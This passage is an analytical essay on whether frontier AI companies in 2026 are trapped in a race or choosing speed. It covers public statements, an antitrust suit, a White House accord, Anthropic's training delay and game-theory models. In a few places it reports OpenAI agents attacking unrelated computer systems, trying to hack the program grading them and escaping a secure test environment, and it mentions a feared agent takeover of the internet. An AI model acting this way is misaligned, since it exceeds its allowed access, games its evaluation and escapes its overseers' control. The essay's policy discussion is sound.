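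After the teams reached an agreement, the facilitator asked each one privately whether it would comply. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. The facilitator made cheating harder if the teams had put more effort into verification.

Some of these results were built into the game. Its designers made companies outpace governments unless governments acted early, so it is unsurprising that companies usually did. The designers also ran the games and wrote the paper, partly from memory, with standard reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They give few counts, so "quite a few" attacks could mean five or fifteen.

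The refusal to delay is more informative, because the players were free to choose and many worried about AI in real life. But they were playing to win, and a catastrophe would only have meant losing the game. The session was also nearly over, so they had little future cooperation to protect, as in the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Role-play is better at revealing moves that planners might overlook, such as an attack by the losing side, than at showing how likely a real government would be to make them.

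## What happened when AI developers said they wanted to slow down?

In the second half of 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that the technology was advancing too fast. Unlike the players in the role-playing games, they had real money at stake and expected to deal with one another for years. By early December, several had promised to let in outside evaluators, and Anthropic had put off training its next model.

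### The July statement

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, which train some of the most capable models, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

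The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would require, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. Some signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, had a large say in how fast their own companies moved.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement because he thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Hunters in a stag hunt need similar knowledge, since each must know that the others want the stag too. After July, a researcher at OpenAI could be sure that many people at Anthropic, Google and Meta also wanted the option of slowing down.

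But signing didn't commit anyone to anything. Staff at a company in a prisoner's dilemma could sign as sincerely as staff at a company in a stag hunt, because both companies would equally like their rivals to slow down. The statement is good evidence that many developers foresaw where the race might lead and disliked it, but it doesn't show whether they would slow down if the others did.

### Nine hours in September

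Over the summer, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face's, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. An Anthropic researcher then resigned, warning of the threat AI posed to humanity, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) recounts.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower AI development. He wanted a slowdown because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weaker models of the time about controlling powerful ones. He argued that an extra year or two of work on current models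 could now greatly reduce the danger.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step, admitting evaluators. A company can do this whatever its rivals do, because it slows the company very little, but a company that limits its speed alone may fall behind. Evaluators could make a speed limit easier to agree on later, because they might quickly notice a company secretly breaking it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sustain pacing over a wider range of risks when they detect cheating sooner.

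Amodei's main rivals answered his essay the same day. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the essay appeared at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m., Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the details needed work but the direction was correct. OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators.

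Berkowitz noted that it remained to be seen whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Altman said that progress would still be rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Nobody outside OpenAI can observe how fast it could otherwise go, so a rival can't tell whether OpenAI is keeping to this standard and gets little assurance from it.

Other leaders rejected the idea. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thought every company already had the incentive and the ability to move at a safe speed, partly because it would be liable for any harm. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of the other companies, said market forces were enough. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed "deliberate pacing" but did not want a handful of companies to control it.

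If Zuckerberg is right that a company looking after its own interests will also protect everyone else, there is no dilemma. Liability does give companies a reason to prevent harms they can pay for. But a company can't pay out more than it is worth, and nobody could collect damages after a disaster that killed everyone, so most of the harm from the worst risks would still fall on other people.

### The lawsuit and the exemption

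Four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind those services on 18 September (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*, 2026). According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they argue that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, largely through their public exchange of 12 September. They say slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent other subscribers across the country.

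These subscribers resemble the two bakers' customers, who lose when the bakers agree to stop undercutting each other. But unlike cheaper bread, better AI brings risks, and getting it sooner exposes subscribers to those risks sooner, along with billions of people who have no subscription.

The plaintiffs' lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled its safety through private agreements. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs object to competitors setting the limits themselves, but not to companies asking the government for regulation.

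Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, and his essay asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. In mid-September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that the idea had some support in the Senate.

AI companies asked for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A "moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse"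 in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

It is unclear how much the law actually prevents. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which reports the views of a group of antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. The Justice Department can give this guidance in a business review letter, which tells companies whether it would challenge a plan. One expert thought existing law could handle legitimate cooperation, but warned that industries had often used safety as a pretext for restricting competition. Another questioned whether regulators are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition.

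Antitrust law gives companies good reason to be wary of agreeing on a speed limit, especially with a lawsuit pending, but it does not stop a company from slowing down on its own. OpenAI did so after an accident. Fortune reported in a headline on 26 September that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. An accident raises a company's own estimate of the risk, so stopping may become its best choice whether or not its rivals stop.

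### An accord that everyone could sign

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists the accord's four layers as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the one-page agreement as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

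Meta and Nvidia signed the accord, although Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed a coordinated slowdown two weeks earlier. The companies gave up little, since the reported terms include no speed limit and no penalty. In Barrett's model of treaties, too, an agreement tends to attract every country only if they have little to gain from it. Amodei called the accord "a start". It does mention future laws, and regular audits would make a later speed limit easier to enforce.

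The companies' other news that day showed how much they stood to gain from speed. OpenAI launched a range of products intended to make AI more capable and independent. Basu also describes Anthropic's leaked share prospectus, in which the company laid out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", but it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

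Product launches and fundraising are weak evidence about pacing, though. OpenAI had probably begun work on its new products well before Amodei's essay, and neither Amodei nor Altman had said pacing meant stopping. A slowdown would show up first in training and research inside the companies. But they were clearly still competing hard for customers and investors.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text and other data. No accident had prompted the delay. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. It also wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it (passage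 quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had paused some model launches and would extend its training delay if necessary. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. Rojas (2026) adds in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related projects.

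Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that the resulting delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities would be far shorter, with a median of two or three days, though it said this was probably a slight underestimate.

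Two or three days is only 5–7% of six weeks. The two differ mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run while its other research continued. Its researchers can use the six weeks to find better methods, which can make up much of the lost time once training begins.

The 14-day wait could matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model. Each model helps to build the next, so each wait also delays the models that follow. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

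Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland estimates that requiring this wait from January 2027 would delay the same two milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. All of these estimates are medians from a model with a wide range of possible results.

These estimates also measure only time, not safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, that protection will still be useful after the company is back on schedule. But if the delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, it is weak evidence that the company will accept a serious disadvantage for the sake of safety. Moving 100 technical staff is probably a larger sacrifice, though some of their alignment work may also improve Anthropic's products.

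### Are the companies trapped or choosing?

Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the July statement that the world was in a "deadly race" that no actor was willing to leave on its own. ABC News observed that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profits and a White House worried about China discouraged them from doing so.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he came to believe AI could not be built safely.

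The fear that authoritarian states would get ahead could not justify rejecting a pause that everyone observed, but the other two reasons could. Amodei wants Anthropic to build advanced AI, and would apparently want this even if its rivals were willing to stop. This makes him unlike the robber in the prisoner's dilemma, who would rather that both stayed silent. But he also thinks competition makes everyone go too fast. If he is right, the companies are choosing to build, but competition may be forcing them to build faster than any of them wants.

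Amodei also argues that rivalry can make AI safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate takes a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The comparison fits the rivals, which adopt the practice to attract staff without aiming to raise standards across the industry, but it fits Anthropic less well because raising those standards is part of its plan.

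The evidence for the hiring effect is Amodei's own recollection, but outsiders can check that OpenAI copied the promise to admit evaluators almost at once. Candidates and customers can see that promise, and it slows a company down very little. They can't easily see whether a company holds back a training run for six weeks because its security isn't good enough. Competition may therefore improve practices that are visible and cause little delay, but do little for the others, just as it doesn't keep chalk out of a baker's flour if customers can't taste it.

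Amodei also concedes that although the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, taking the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race for speed as well as a race to the top. He thinks this is a bad tradeoff because even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and he points out that a company can set an example from second place. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in, which would make it seem more appealing to other companies than it is.

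Some critics doubt that the companies want to slow down. On the night of 12 September, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their talk of slowing down was "just another bid for regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules written for its own benefit.

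Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Amodei was sincere but that his concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Five days after the essay, he pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic, which went public in November. Karpf also argued that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. He was especially doubtful about the evaluators. The government requires banks to have supervisors in their offices, whereas AI companies would be inviting in people who might later want to work for them. He compared this to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

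Karpf's point about the evaluators is strong, because an inspector the company can dismiss may hesitate to report bad news. His point that the proposals benefit Anthropic is weaker. An agreement that gets rivals out of a trap benefits all of them, so the proposer's own gain is no sign of bad faith. Proposals that helped Anthropic and hurt its competitors would be more suspicious.

The companies may also have helped create the pressure they complain about. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". A government that believes this is less likely to help companies slow down. But Wang was not among those calling for a slowdown in September 2026, and the companies that were might be unable to slow down because of a belief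 that others spread.

### Would it matter if one company stopped?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Many developers argue more broadly that a company that refuses to build AI changes nothing, because others will build it anyway.

Suppose three companies would reach some dangerous capability after 12, 14 and 15 months. If only the first stops, the capability arrives after 14 months instead of 12. If only the second or third stops, it still arrives after 12. Each company can truthfully say that the others would get there without it, but none would get there if all three stopped.

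The argument is therefore weakest for the company in front. If six weeks are "very substantial", so are the two months in this example, and two months may be too low an estimate because the other companies learn from the leader's discoveries and hurry to catch up. Amodei himself says that being ahead accelerates the field, which implies that a leader's departure would slow it down.

He says that Anthropic does make a difference, because its example can make the industry safer than it would be if the company didn't exist. This is a better argument than replaceability, but the two are hard to reconcile. If a company can change how its rivals behave, another company wouldn't simply take its place. Whether Anthropic has done more good by its example than harm by speeding up the field is a factual question, but nobody can observe what the industry would have been like without it.

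### The lead over China

The American companies' agreement would not bind Chinese developers. Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Amodei accepts that Chinese competition limits how far democracies can slow down. He warned that Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them if they gave up more than their lead. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in developing AI, so it is unlikely to accept a slowdown that threatens that lead.

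Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if Anthropic's six-week delay held back the whole American frontier by six weeks, it would use up only an eighth to a quarter of that lead. If the true delay is two or three days, it would use up less than 2%. American companies' closest rivals are one another, and while competition with China may explain why they won't stop for years, it doesn't explain why they haven't slowed down by a month or two.

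The American lead over China could change too. Chinese companies learn from American models, so they might also progress more slowly if there were fewer new ones. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which could preserve or lengthen the lead.

How much the limit matters depends on how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks another year or two could make a great difference. Lifland and his colleagues think it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the lead allows. They would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

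According to ABC News, Amodei considers several kinds of agreement with China possible. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. He argues that each side would give up little by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers without removing either side's deterrent. But those treaties were between powers with roughly equal arsenals. China would find a limit much less attractive if it kept the United States ahead while the United States also withheld chips.

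### What conduct would settle it?

Sacks's dare is a poor test of whether a company is trapped or only wants favourable rules, because either kind of company would hesitate to slow down alone. Slowing down alone is more informative, but only to the extent that the company gives something up by doing it. By that measure, Anthropic's delay counts a little in its favour, its transfer of staff counts more, and a long delay that let a rival take the lead would count for a great deal.

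Removing a legal obstacle could help show which companies really want to slow down. If the Justice Department said that companies could legally agree to limit the pace of AI development, a company that wanted a limit would start negotiating at once, while one that preferred to race would find another reason to wait. Altman has already said that OpenAI doesn't need an exemption to begin, so he can't easily blame the lack of one if nothing happens.

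The rules a company supports can also be evidence of its motives. Audits and paperwork cost a large company relatively little but can keep small ones out, so a company that wants protection from competitors should favor them. A cap on the computing power used for AI research would mainly restrict the leading companies. Amodei supports mandatory audits, but he also supports a waiting period that would restrain Anthropic itself. Lifland says that Amodei is less convinced than the AI Futures Project of the value of a cap, and prefers rules that block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. This could be self-interest or an honest disagreement about what works. It would be easier to judge if Anthropic had to choose between a cap and no limit.

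A company that wants to slow down but can't do so alone could also make a specific conditional offer, such as to stop training larger models for three months if four named rivals did the same and evaluators could check. Unlike general praise for slowing down, this would be a commitment. It would carry little risk because, as with an assurance contract, the offer would lapse if any rival refused. A company that feared another antitrust suit could send the offer to the government as a proposed rule, since even the subscribers who are suing don't object to companies asking for regulation.
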